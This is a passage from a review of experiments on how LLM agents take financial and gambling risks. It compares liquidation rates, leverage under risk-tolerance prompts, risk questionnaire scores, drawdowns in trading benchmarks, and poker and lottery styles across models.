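| Median position | $3,500 | $5,000 |
| Forced closures | 0.7% | 4.3% |

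A position is forcibly closed, or liquidated, when losses have used up nearly all the money behind it. The median position would gain or lose about $11 in a typical hour in the calmest group and about $88 in the most volatile group. An agent that wanted to take the same risk in both would have cut its leverage to about 0.9 in the volatile group. The agents' leverage is therefore weak evidence of how much risk they wanted, and the pattern looks like poor position sizing.

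Stating a danger correctly evidently didn't make agents act on it. In 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, agents worked out and stated how far the price could move before a forced closure, but they chose the same position sizes anyway. Of these positions, 5.8% ended in forced closure, compared with 1.2% of the others. The researchers think the agents stated this distance when they were already trading aggressively.

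Forced closures also depended heavily on how often an agent traded, which a bank would have missed if it had looked only at the risk-tolerance setting. Trend-following agents with the highest trading-frequency setting held about 11% of the positions but had 62% of the forced closures. Trend-following agents with lower frequency settings had no forced closures in 411 positions.

The risk-tolerance setting is an instruction, so the rise in leverage shows that agents comply with their users, not that they know their own risk attitudes. The agents didn't answer a risk questionnaire or choose between lotteries. The simulated accounts also closed losing positions later than the real exchange would have, so the rates of forced closure may not apply to real trading.

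Other trading experiments suggest that instructions have uneven effects. In *AlphaAgents* (2025), an agent told to be risk-averse recommended selling a company's shares because of their volatility, but recommended buying them when told to be risk-neutral. A risk-seeking version produced almost the same output as the risk-neutral one, so the researchers left it out of their final evaluation. Similarly, no personality prompt made GPT-4o risk-seeking for gains when it priced gambles.

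Questionnaire answers don't seem to have that ceiling. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, gave a stockbroker's risk questionnaire to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Replacing "risk-neutral" with "risk-seeking" in the prompt nearly doubled every model's risk score, which rose from 21.7 to 39.0 for GPT-4o. If the same held for the agents in *AlphaAgents*, an agent could score much higher on the questionnaire and still recommend nearly the same shares. But Cho and colleagues didn't have their models invest, so this comparison combines separate experiments with different prompts.

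Realised losses are an even less direct sign of risk appetite. *StockBench* (2025) measures maximum drawdown, the largest fall in a portfolio's value from a peak to a later low. Over four months, every model tested had a smaller drawdown than a buy-and-hold portfolio, which fell by 15.2%. The best models' portfolios fell by about 11% to 14%. An agent could get a similar result without any skill by keeping a fifth of its money in cash, which would reduce a 15.2% fall to about 12%.

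An agent's design can also determine much of the risk it takes. In *TrustTrade* (2026), agents that had to invest all their money earned higher returns but had larger drawdowns than agents that could invest part of it. Comparing those drawdowns with questionnaire answers would partly measure the effect of the investment rule. Neither experiment compares drawdowns with the same model's risk questionnaire or lottery choices.

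### Comparing results across experiments

Five developers have a model in both the poker study and the study with drones, patients and portfolios, although the versions differ. OpenAI's model is the boldest of the five both in poker and in the ranking that was consistent across the other three tasks. Claude is the most cautious in that ranking but bolder than Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek in poker. The rank correlation is between 0.1 and 0.3, depending on how Qwen and DeepSeek are ordered in poker. With five models this proves very little, but it doesn't support the idea that a risk attitude stable across three tasks carries over to a fourth.

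Lottery choices don't obviously predict poker style either. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both followed expected value closely in lotteries with stated odds, but the later GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were at opposite ends of the range of poker styles. Models that choose similarly when given the odds can still judge a poker hand differently.

Dhoot and colleagues came closest to combining all three measures. They tested their trained models on lotteries, tool use and budgets, and also gave the models statements expressing different attitudes to risk. But each tool and budget test involved a single decision, so the results don't show what the models would do after a run of losses.

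Their results also include a clear case of an error that looks like a risk preference. After training on a description of moderate risk aversion, the largest Gemma model answered without calculating and was too cautious on every question that tested the intended degree of caution. Under the target formula, it should have chosen a 50% chance of $100 over a certain $37, but a certain $39 over that same chance. A model can't distinguish these two cases without calculating, even if it accurately describes itself as moderately risk-averse.
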